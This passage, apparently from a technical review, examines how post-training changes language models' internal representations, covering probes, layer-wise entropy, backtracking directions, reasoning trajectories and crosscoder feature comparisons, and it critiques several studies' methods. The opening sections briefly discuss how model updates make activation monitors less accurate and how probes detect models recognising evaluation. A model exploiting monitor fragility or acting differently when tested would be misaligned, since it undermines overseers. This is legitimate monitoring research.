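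Further fine-tuning, however, can make existing probes less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two instruction-tuned models and then updated the models. After LoRA fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Storing the weights at lower precision caused large drops in only 1 to 3% of cases. Across all updates, probes for private information were the most fragile and refusal probes the least. Newly fitted probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present but encoded differently. In one set of tests, realigning the hidden states without new labels repaired all 111 failed cases.

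Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text and chose the best layer, whereas Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt at six fixed layers. The model prepares its answer at the last token, and Laubrock found that post-training acted largely through tokens after the text.

A monitor seems to need the most careful retesting after SFT. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes to detect whether Olmo models recognise that they are being tested. The probe directions in the SFT, DPO and final reasoning checkpoints had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model. In a preliminary test of models trained only with RL, Tsatsos found hidden states almost identical to the base model's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998.

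### Treating each layer as a policy

In RL, a model's policy is the set of probabilities from which it picks its next token. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, calculate such probabilities at every layer:

p(l) = softmax( U · h(l) )

Unlike the logit lens, this formula leaves out the normalisation. The team also applies the formula separately to the output of each attention block and each MLP. They then measure the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and near zero when one token has almost all the probability.

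While models solved mathematics problems, entropy was high in early layers and close to zero in the top layers. Llama models narrowed to a few tokens only in the last three layers, whereas Qwen models narrowed more gradually. The change in entropy from each block's input to its output also differed between models. In Qwen3-4B, MLPs raised entropy in layers 1 to 6, changed it little in layers 7 to 26, and lowered it in layers 27 to 36. Llama's MLPs raised it slightly in almost every layer until the last. Attention raised entropy throughout Qwen3 but lowered it in Qwen2.5-Math.

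Tan and colleagues describe high entropy as exploration and falling entropy as convergence on an answer. But without normalisation, entropy also depends on the length of the hidden-state vector. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Making the vector ten times longer without changing its direction gives scores of 10 and 0, which raises the first token's probability above 99.99%. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so entropy would tend to fall even if their direction stayed the same. The block-by-block comparison has a similar problem, because it normalises a block's input but not its output.

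Further training hardly changed these patterns. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version had similar entropy profiles, as did Qwen3-4B and its base model. This suggests that architecture and pretraining largely determine the profile. However, two models can have the same entropy at a layer while favouring completely different tokens.

The team then tried training an inner layer first, applying a GRPO-style loss to that layer's probabilities for 20 or 30 steps before continuing with ordinary GRPO. The first loss could change only that layer, the layers below it and the output matrix. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks. The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with extra mid-training.

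| Model (layers) | GRPO only | Layer 6 first | Intermediate layer first | Late layer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 55.1 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (36) | 64.2 | 66.4 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B (28) | 18.6 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 19.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B (32) | 24.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 27.8 |

The best choice was always the last layer whose MLP raised entropy, which was layer 6 in the Qwen models and a layer near the top in the OctoThinker models. This supports using entropy to choose the layer, although all three choices worked about equally well in Qwen3-4B. The length of the first phase mattered much more. Extending it from 30 steps to 50 on Qwen3-4B lowered the final score from 58.5 to 42.1, and extending it to 70 lowered the score to 9.9. This is probably because the upper layers, which the first phase did not train, could no longer handle the altered hidden states from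 the lower layers.

When layer 6 was trained first, its hidden states became more like those of the final layer. This shows that training can make an early layer produce something closer to an answer, but not that the layer did so before training. The gain from training layer 6 first may also come partly from training lower layers more than upper ones. Ordinary GRPO with a smaller learning rate above layer 6 scored 58.1 on Qwen3-4B, almost as high as training that layer first.

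### A direction in the base model that triggers backtracking later

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try something else, typically after writing "Wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates the origin of this backtracking in a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and another language model marked the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. The team then ran both the base and distilled models over the same solutions.

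At layer 10 of each model, researchers averaged the hidden states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per model. They added each direction to the hidden states of both models while the models generated text, and measured backtracking by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm". The base model's direction made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own direction did. Neither direction produced these words in the base model.

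The direction from the base model caused backtracking when added to the distilled model, but not when added to the base model. This suggests that distillation didn't create the signal from nothing, and that the base model lacked a complete backtracking mechanism. Ward and colleagues therefore describe the direction as repurposed, meaning that it existed before distillation but gained a new effect on what the model writes. The experiment suggests that some of the important changes are above layer 10, in how the model responds to the signal, but it doesn't isolate those layers because the two models' other hidden states also differed.

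The direction does more than make "wait" more likely. When the team applied the output matrix to the base model's direction, the result did not favour the backtracking words. The direction also increased backtracking much more than the control directions did, though random noise increased it somewhat too. The direction may represent something more general, such as doubt about the previous step. A base model could learn this in pretraining because it helps to predict when a writer will change course.

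The cosine similarity between the two models' directions was about 0.74, an angle of 42 degrees. Tsatsos found that directions for unrelated properties also remained fairly similar after distillation, which weakens this as evidence of a special shared signal. The effect on the distilled model's writing is better evidence. The absence of an effect in the base model is less certain, because counting "wait" and "hmm" could miss changes of course expressed in other words.

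The direction is also only part of the mechanism. It was present in much of the distilled model's ordinary reasoning and did not reliably predict backtracking, which sometimes happened without it. Ward and colleagues tested one distilled model, so their result shows that repurposing can happen, but not how much of a model's reasoning arises this way or whether RL has the same effect.

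## How hidden states move while a model writes out its reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and every layer computes a new hidden state for each of them. Post-training might help the hidden states contain more of the solution as soon as the model has processed the problem, or it might help the model write text that brings it closer to the solution. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by probing seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B before and during their reasoning. They conclude that post-training changes little before the reasoning starts, and that most of the progress toward the solution comes from the content of the text. On their measure, the first conclusion holds up fairly well, but the second is less secure because the probe may often have picked up an answer that the text already stated.

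### Before the model writes anything

Two of the seven models had only pretraining. These were the base model and Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematics. Another two were the instruction-tuned versions of these models. Two more were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and the last came from applying GRPO directly to Qwen2.5-Math.

The team used four tasks. In ZebraPuzzle, the model uses clues about the residents of several houses to work out who lives where. In MuseD, it works out what follows from a chain of up to 25 statements such as "All W are Rho". MATH consists of competition problems. HaluEval, the control task, consists of general-knowledge questions that require little reasoning. A probe requires a fixed set of labels, so the team turned every task into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions.

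An ordinary linear probe can't handle a question like "Does Alice live in house 1?", because the right label depends on the person and the house. The team therefore added the person and the house after the puzzle, between new marker tokens. They trained only the markers' embeddings, a rank-4 adjustment to the model's other token embeddings, and a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state at the final layer.

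The table shows the largest gain over the base model, in percentage points, by any of the other six models. The probe gain is for the problem alone, before any reasoning. The generation gain is for answers the models wrote out.

| Task | Probe gain | Generation gain |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraPuzzle, hard, true or false | 2.05 | 30.05 |
| MuseD, hard, true or false | 3.56 | 19.96 |
| MATH, true or false | 10.75 | 49.05 |
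| MATH, two choices | 12.05 | 54.25 |
| HaluEval, two choices | 4.22 | 32.15 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the probe improved by less than 5 points in nearly all training stages, but on MATH it improved by more than twice that. Their table includes Qwen2.5-Math, whose extra mathematical pretraining may account for much of the difference. They also report that reasoning training sometimes lowered the probe's accuracy on MATH and ZebraPuzzle. When they repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B models, none of which had extra mathematical pretraining, the probe's accuracy on true-or-false MATH questions rose by 4.15 points, while the accuracy of generated answers rose by 57.40.

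Reasoning explains only part of the gap between the two columns. Generation improved by 32 points on HaluEval, even though the task requires hardly any reasoning. A base model can lose points by not giving its answer in the requested form, whereas a probe always picks one of the labels.

Before any reasoning, the probe was more accurate than the model's written answers in 10 of the 16 task versions. The team takes this as a sign of latent reasoning ability from pretraining. But the probe had been trained on thousands of labelled examples, up to 20,000 per task, and the model had not. On the harder tasks, the probe's advantage over guessing was also modest for the base model. It scored 60% on hard true-or-false ZebraPuzzle questions and 65% on the MATH ones, where guessing gives 50%.

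As a control, the team fitted the same probe to a model with random weights. The probe scored close to chance on most tasks, but on the two easier levels of multiple-choice MuseD it reached 55% and 57%, where guessing gives 25%. Some of the probe's accuracy on that task must have come from its own trainable parts.

The team also derives a limit on what the probe could fit without help from the model. With N examples and a probe that can store P bits,

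expected training accuracy ≤ 1/2 + √( 0.35 × P / N )

This limit is below 100% only if P is less than about 0.72 N, or 14,400 bits for 20,000 examples. The probe has more trainable parameters than that, so the formula rules out very little, and the random-weights control is the better evidence.

### As the text grows

To follow the hidden state during reasoning, the team split each model's answer at line breaks. They gave the model the problem, a growing portion of the answer, and then the probe's question.

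As the text grew, the probe's accuracy stayed roughly level on HaluEval. It rose on ZebraPuzzle and MATH, with the largest gains in the two distilled models. On MuseD, where the probe started nearly perfect, accuracy tended to fall, especially in the strongest reasoning models. More text can apparently make an answer harder to recover when the model could already work it out in a single pass.

The team then tested whether the probe's confidence in the right answer predicted whether the model would solve the problem, using the ordinary instruction-tuned model and one distilled model. Confidence measured before the reasoning predicted success little better than chance, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.61. Confidence measured after the reasoning had an AUC between 0.62 and 0.95. The two confidence measurements were also only weakly related (r² of 0.10 or less).

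Zhang and colleagues infer that the model does not simply write out an answer it already had. That seems right for hard problems, but the weak correlations are little evidence for it. The early probe was barely better than guessing on those problems, so its confidence was mostly noise and would correlate weakly with anything.

### Swapping the text

A model that has written a long solution has done more computation than one that has only processed the problem, and it also has useful text to draw on. If the model has also had post-training, its weights differ too. The team ran experiments with swapped text to try to separate these three factors.

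For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe's results depended mostly on which model had written the text. Filler (a row of dots), up to five repetitions of the problem, and reasoning about an unrelated decryption puzzle did not help. The probe also did better on the base model when that model processed reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 than when it processed its own. The team concludes that the meaning of the text is the main cause of the change, and suggests that this is why distillation works so well on weak models.

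This particular model gained nothing from the filler dots, but a model may need training to make use of filler. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites work in which researchers trained models to compute over "pause tokens", which have no content. Also, the weights matter little only once the text is fixed. The distilled model wrote better text because post-training had changed its weights.

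### The answer may already be in the text

A more serious problem is that the probe's question comes after the reasoning. One of the team's examples asks for the value of 2x² + 3x + 4 when x = −2, and the probe must classify the candidate answer 7 as correct or incorrect. If the reasoning ends with the value 6, the model only has to compare 7 with 6.

This would explain most of the results. Dots and unrelated reasoning don't contain the answer, so they don't help. A stronger model's text contains the right answer more often, so it helps even the base model. The probe's confidence would also match the model's success after the reasoning, because a correct written answer leads to both.

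One way to test this would be to cut the text just before the answer first appears, or to change the stated answer and see whether the probe's judgment changes too. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which studies when models can succeed without their chain of thought, uses related controls that shuffle the chain's sentences, shuffle all its tokens, or keep only a fraction of it. Shuffling the tokens would be especially informative here because it destroys the argument but leaves the final number somewhere in the text. A probe that still did well would probably not depend on the argument.

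Because of memory limits, the team kept only the first 5,120 tokens of each context, although the models could write far more. Some chains must have been cut off before the final answer, so copying that answer can't explain the probe's success on them. But reasoning models often state an answer early and then check it, so even a shortened chain may contain the answer.

The cut at 5,120 tokens could also explain why the probe predicted the distilled model's success poorly on hard true-or-false ZebraPuzzle questions. The probe's confidence after the reasoning had an AUC of only 0.62 for that model, compared with 0.86 for the instruction-tuned one. On MATH, the distilled model had the higher AUC, 0.90 compared with 0.70. Zhang and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that reasoning models are no better at turning what they represent into correct answers. But if the distilled model's puzzle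 solutions often ran past 5,120 tokens, the probe was often applied to unfinished reasoning.

There is other evidence that hidden states contain information that isn't in the text. Kudo and colleagues' probes usually found an intermediate answer shortly before the model wrote it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states from a chain of thought into another run, and could recover the right answer even when the chain had ended in a wrong one. So copying from the text is unlikely to explain all of the rise, but we can't determine from Zhang and colleagues' experiments how much it does explain.

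They also measured only the final layer, so their results don't show where in the network an answer forms, or whether post-training moves that point to an earlier or later layer.

### Step by step, at every layer

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, studied three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The prompt told the models to start each step with the word "Step" and to put a marker before the final answer. The team took the hidden states just before each "Step" and the marker, and trained probes at every layer to identify which step came next, or whether the answer did.

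Probes identified the first step with over 99% accuracy at every layer of all three models. Later steps were harder to identify in the lower layers. For the fifth step, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at layer 0 and passed 90% only after layer 6. Probes fitted to one model usually kept at least 90% accuracy on the others. The base model's hidden states evidently encode its place in a solution much as the trained models' do.

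The models differed most clearly at the end of the reasoning. At layer 0, a probe could predict that the answer marker was next with over 99% accuracy in the distilled model, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. Sun and colleagues conclude that distillation makes the model converge on its ending at an earlier layer. But a hidden state at the bottom of the network mostly reflects the current token, and each model was processing its own text. The distilled model may end its reasoning with a more predictable word or line break, which would make the answer marker easier to predict without any change in how the layers work.

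The team also used a classifier to predict from hidden states whether the instruction-tuned model's final answer would be right. Its AUC was only 0.61 to 0.63 in the first few steps, but by the end of the solution it averaged 0.83 across layers and peaked at 0.87 at layer 29 of 32. Zhang and colleagues' probe might have succeeded by comparing a candidate answer with the text, but this classifier had no candidate answer. It could still have relied on signs of difficulty, such as a long or untidy solution.

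### Movement across tokens and layers

Another approach measures how far hidden states move rather than what they contain. Gjølbye and colleagues found that, after correcting for answer length, hidden states took more direct paths on harder problems. They also compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. The table gives the median correlation between problem difficulty and path directness after the same correction.

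| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic (satisfiability) | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups differ clearly only in programming. Difficulty probes, applied before the models began to write, did not show the same difference. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that post-training changes little at that point. These correlations are medians over five layers, so they don't show at what depth the difference arises.

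For each token at each layer, Furuya and Tanimura measured how far the hidden state was from the previous token's (the change over time) and from the one in the layer below (the change over depth). They arranged these distances in grids of tokens by layers and subtracted the average grid for wrong answers from the average grid for right ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, right answers usually involved larger changes, particularly near the end of the text. The extra change over time was spread across many of the higher layers, while the extra change over depth was concentrated in a few. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinary model, these changes differed little between right and wrong answers.

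The residual stream partly explains this pattern, because an extra change over time that starts in one layer can persist through all the higher layers, while change over depth belongs to a single layer.

The comparison between the two models is weak evidence about reasoning training because they come from different families and the Llama model is about thirteen times larger. Furuya and Tanimura therefore made a second comparison within one family, using a score that combines the two grids. For each token, the score averages the change over time across layers, with weights that grow exponentially with the change over depth. If one layer adds a vector of length 50 and another adds one of length 40, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight. In practice, the score is close to the change over time at whichever layer adds the longest vector.

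On mathematics problems with whole-number answers, the score rose from Qwen3-4B-Base to the post-trained Qwen3-4B, and rose again when the post-trained model used its thinking mode. On GPQA-Diamond, the score was highest for the post-trained model with thinking off. Turning thinking on raised accuracy substantially but lowered the score to the base model's level. The score also fell steadily as the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same mathematics problems, although accuracy improved slightly.

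Furuya and Tanimura suggest that recalling facts dilutes the score on GPQA, and that fine-tuning replaces reasoning with memorized patterns. Both explanations are plausible. But if higher accuracy can go with either a higher or a lower score, we can't tell from the score alone whether training has improved a model's reasoning.

Shorter answers were more often right, so the token count predicted correctness about as well as the score did. For Qwen3-4B on MATH500, the AUC was 0.69 for the score and 0.71 for the token count. The score still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, so it reflects more than length.

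The direction of the hidden states seems to predict success about as well as the distance they move. When cosine similarities replaced the distances, the AUC was often well below 0.5, and the paper concludes that the signal is mainly in the size of the movement. But an AUC far below 0.5 is informative, because one can reverse the prediction. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens had an AUC of 0.17, which becomes 0.83 when reversed, compared with 0.84 for the full score.

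### Do reasoning models settle into lasting states?

A solution might also have phases, such as setting up the problem, calculating and checking. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, looked for such phases in the hidden states of four base models and their reasoning counterparts. Three of the counterparts are distilled models and the fourth is QwQ-32B. The team took the hidden state at the end of each sentence and compressed it to a short vector z. They then fitted a model in which the solution is always in one of K states, and each state s has its own rule for the next step:

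z(next) = A(s) · z + b(s) + noise

A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from each state to every other state, or of staying in the same one. The team chose K with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters.

They report that reasoning training consistently makes the transitions more structured. They measure this by the total variation distance (TVD) between each state's transition probabilities and a uniform distribution. With K states, if the probability of staying put is p and no other transition is more likely than 1/K, the TVD is p − 1/K. The last column of the table gives this value, calculated from the averages in the first two columns with the effective number of states as K.

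| Base → reasoning model | Effective number of states | Chance of staying | Reported TVD | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen, 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

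The calculated values match the reported ones to within about 0.02. The consistent rise in TVD is therefore hardly a separate finding, since it follows from the models having more states or staying in them longer. Neither of those changes is consistent across models, because the number of states barely changes in Llama, and persistence, which the paper's title emphasises, barely changes in two of the Qwen pairs.

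The team's controls rule out several artifacts. When they shuffled the sentences of each solution, the switching model predicted the next step worse than a single linear rule did, so the order of the sentences matters. The difference between base and reasoning models remained when they changed how they trained the compression step or removed the assumption that favoured staying in the same state. It also remained when they used only GSM8K problems that both models had solved, with K fixed at 5. In that test, the 14B base model stayed in a state for 2.9 sentences on average and its reasoning counterpart for 8.7.

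These controls don't account for length or writing style. Reasoning models usually write more sentences, and more data can justify more states. A base model that solves a problem in five sentences also can't stay in one state for eight sentences. The chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next depends on style too. It is about two thirds if a model spends three sentences on each phase, and rises to about 90% if the model spreads the same phase over ten.

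The states seem to correspond to kinds of sentences. In the 1.5B reasoning model, one state accounted for 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. A model that writes more of these sentences could need more states to describe it, even if its layers process any given sentence the same way as before. Running both models over the same solutions would help to distinguish a change in how the layers process text from a change in what the model writes.

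#### Depth and training time

To see how much the states matter at different depths, Harrasse and colleagues applied each state's rule to the wrong sentences and measured how much worse the predictions became. The predictions worsened more in later layers, which they interpret as the structure consolidating with depth. But this test alters the researchers' fitted description, not the language model, so it doesn't show that the later layers create the structure. Those layers may just carry it in a form that is easier to predict. The difference between base and reasoning models was most stable in the middle layers, and TVD became less reliable in the deepest ones.

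The team also tracked the states while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. At layer 31, the effective number of states on MATH-500 rose from about 2 to about 9 in the first quarter of training. On GSM8K it rose only from 5 to 6. TVD peaked around the middle of training and then fell somewhat. The chance of staying in a state fell over the run, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. The team thinks persistence may need longer training or full fine-tuning to recover.

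#### Moving the states into a base model

Finally, the team tried to give base models the dynamics of their reasoning counterparts. Every 20 tokens, they nudged the base model's hidden state towards the reasoning model's most likely next state. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges and eight new attempts, the 1.5B Qwen model solved 60% of these problems from GSM8K and 24% from MATH-500. Llama solved 46% and 33%, respectively.

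The baseline of zero makes these results look stronger than they are. If a base model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Eight new attempts without nudging would still have a 57% chance of at least one success. The team should have compared the nudged model with fresh attempts by the unmodified one, and ideally with random nudges of the same size.

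If the nudges do help, they probably do so by changing the text the model writes. The team applied them at layer 31 in Llama and layer 27 in the small Qwen model, which are the last layers when counting from zero. Later tokens cannot attend to the last layer's output, so a nudge there can affect the rest of the solution only by changing which token the model writes next.

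## Features and attention heads that appear during post-training

A model could get better at reasoning by gaining new parts or by using its old ones differently. To find out which, researchers match the parts of two checkpoints and look for any that matter only in the later one. Some match features, which are directions that each tend to represent one concept, and others match attention heads. Both kinds of study find that SFT adds many new parts and RL adds fewer. This difference is probably real, though the most common method can exaggerate it. There is much less evidence that the new parts cause the improvement, mainly because the experiments don't compare them with randomly chosen parts.

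### How a crosscoder matches features

Chopra's feature dictionary came from the model before fine-tuning, so it had no entries for anything that fine-tuning created. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from the original and fine-tuned models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare SFT with RL.

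Both models process the same text. For one token at one layer, let h(base) and h(new) be the two hidden states. The crosscoder first turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU( E(base) · h(base) + E(new) · h(new) + b )

Here E(base) and E(new) are learned matrices, b is a learned vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each hidden state from this shared list. Every feature k has one direction for each model, d_k(base) and d_k(new), and the rebuilt states are

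ĥ(base) = Σ f_k d_k(base) + c(base)

ĥ(new) = Σ f_k d_k(new) + c(new)

where c is a learned constant for each model. Training lowers the loss

loss = |h(base) − ĥ(base)|² + |h(new) − ĥ(new)|² + β Σ f_k ( |d_k(base)| + |d_k(new)| )

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the hidden states. The last is a sparsity penalty, which favours explaining each token with only a few features.

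Because the two models share the feature strengths, a feature that matters to only one of them needs a direction only in that model. The lengths of the two directions therefore suggest which model a feature belongs to:

relative norm = |d(new)| / ( |d(base)| + |d(new)| )

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and 1 means only the new model uses it. Lengths of 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one give 0.75, so the feature is present in both but stronger in the new one.

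### How the penalty can make a shared feature look new

The base model may still have a concept even when the feature's relative norm is 1. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can produce these false positives.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has a strength of 1 whenever it is active, and that the concept really contributes a vector of length 3 to the new model's hidden state and one of length 1 to the base model's. With β = 2, the best length x for each direction is the one that minimises the error plus the penalty:

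new model: (3 − x)² + 2x, which is lowest at x = 2

base model: (1 − x)² + 2x, which is lowest at x = 0

The relative norm is now 1 instead of 0.75. The concept is still in the base model, but leaving it unexplained adds less to the loss than giving it a direction.

The other problem is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can describe a shared concept with one feature that has a direction of length 1 in each model, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 (ignoring β). It can also use two features that switch on together, one with a direction of length 1 only in the base model and the other with the same only in the new model. The penalty is again 2, so the loss does not favour the single feature. After the split, one feature looks new and the other looks lost. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with directions that had a cosine similarity of 1.

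To see how common these problems are, they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13. For each feature that looked specific to the chat model, they calculated what multiple of its direction best explained the base model's hidden states, and divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder rebuilt, to detect decoupling, and for the part it missed, to detect shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 apparently new features failed the test. The team found similar effects in models trained with RL.

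Their fix, BatchTopK, removes the penalty. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the n × k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes short directions to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the duplicate uses up one of the n × k activations. By the same test, most of the apparently new features in this crosscoder were genuine.

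These features also affected the model's output. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the upper layers of the chat model. Near the start of an answer, adding the half of the features with higher relative norms reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by only 6%. With the original crosscoder, features with higher relative norms did no better than the rest.

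Over full answers, the repaired crosscoder's features still held no more of the difference between the models than the part of the hidden state it failed to rebuild. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a concept learned in post-training from an old one that now activates in different places. About 40% of the features specific to the chat model were active mainly on the tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's, so a comparison on plain text would miss many of them.

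Relative norms from different papers are not always comparable. Minder and colleagues use a formula that gives 0.83 for lengths of 3 and 1.

### SFT and RL from the same base model

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the 47,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues used, and again compared SFT on a stronger model's solutions with GRPO. They then trained crosscoders on only the middle layer, so their results can't show at what depth features appear.

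After either kind of training, most features had relative norms near 0.5. SFT also produced many above 0.8, some close to 1, and a noticeable number near 0. RL produced few at either end. The team found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also trained a crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together and calculated each model's share of a feature's total length. For example, lengths of 1, 3 and 1 give shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so the feature belongs mainly to the SFT model. The SFT model again had many more features of its own than the RL model.

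Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT adds specialised features and discards old ones. But their crosscoders use the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, and decoupling would also make features appear to be gained and lost together. They used the same penalty for RL, so it can't fully explain why SFT has more of both. However, shrinkage makes little difference when a concept contributes almost equally to both models, as it usually will if their hidden states are nearly the same. Some of the contrast between SFT and RL may therefore just reflect the larger changes in hidden states that the similarity measures already showed for SFT.

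The crosscoders' training text could matter too. Half of it was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the SFT model's output more than the RL model's, so features that the RL model uses mainly when writing solutions in its own style would have had less chance to appear.

To follow features over time, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each training run and trained a separate crosscoder between each checkpoint and the base model. They listed the 50 features with the highest relative norms at every checkpoint. During SFT, many features stayed on the list from early in training. During RL, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end. They infer that SFT establishes its features early, while RL keeps reorganising them.

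The SFT half of this conclusion is more convincing than the RL half. A list of the top 50 features is informative only if they stand out from the rest, and after RL most relative norms are close to 0.5. If two features have true values of 0.52 and 0.53, an error of 0.02 in fitting the crosscoder can easily reverse their order. The lists could change completely even if the model's features did not. Shi and colleagues also point out that separately trained crosscoders need not give the same feature the same number, but they do not explain how they matched features across checkpoints. Training two crosscoders with different random seeds on a single RL checkpoint would show how much of the turnover in the lists comes from the method.

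### Fifty features said to control generalization

The training problems were all mathematical, but RL also improved some scores on other subjects. The 4B model's score on SciQ rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with RL, while SFT lowered it to 51.8%. To find the features responsible, Shi and colleagues selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right from each of five multiple-choice tests on science, medicine and common sense. They measured how much stronger each feature was in the RL model at the last token of these questions, and kept those whose increase was at least 20% of the largest. Fifty features met this threshold on all five tests in the 4B model, and 16 did in the 7B model.

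The team then set these features to zero in the RL model, or to a fixed high value of 3.0 in the base model. The table shows the change in the percentage of the selected questions each model answered correctly. The team did not use the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | 4B: removed from RL model | 4B: amplified in base | 7B: removed from RL model | 7B: amplified in base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
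| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues take this as proof that the features cause the RL model's wider improvement, but their choice of questions makes the results hard to interpret. On these questions, the RL model starts with a score of 100% and the base model with 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's.

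If amplifying the features only changed the base model's choices at random, the model would be right 25% of the time on questions with four options, or 33% if it always switched to a different option. The average gains on the first five tests were in the same range, at 33 points for the 4B model and 29 for the 7B model. The gains on LogiQA, which has four options, were also about what guessing would give. On PIQA, which has two, guessing would have gained 50 points, more than the features did. A few results are better than guessing, most clearly the 7B model's on SciQ.

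Shi and colleagues do not report an obvious control, which is to change the same number of randomly chosen features, matched for how active they are. Scores on the complete tests would also help, because amplifying features that carry a real ability should raise the base model's overall score, whereas scrambling its choices should lower the score wherever the model was doing better than chance.

The feature selection could also be unreliable. The encoder sums contributions from both models, but to measure a feature in one model, the team used only that model's half of the encoder. When two models have nearly identical hidden states, as they usually do before and after RL, training updates both halves in nearly the same way. If the halves began with different random values, much of that difference would remain after training. Some features would then look stronger in the RL model on every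 test, which might partly explain why the lists for different tests overlapped by as much as 80%.

It is also unclear how much of the wider improvement comes from better reasoning. The team tested the models with evaluation software that normally scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options, with no chain of thought. The 4B base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for five options, and RL raised this to 50.5%. The 7B base model already scored 77.6%, and RL lowered that slightly. RL may have taught the smaller model to handle the answer format better, without transferring any skill from mathematics.

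### Features that precede "wait"

Researchers can also find reasoning features by looking for the words that activate them. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on distilled models and their base models. According to Shi and colleagues, Baek and Tegmark identified self-reflection features by words such as "Wait", and contrast features by "But" and "However". A feature found this way may represent the word and not the act of reconsidering. Ma and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern about features that researchers select by comparing reasoning text with other text.

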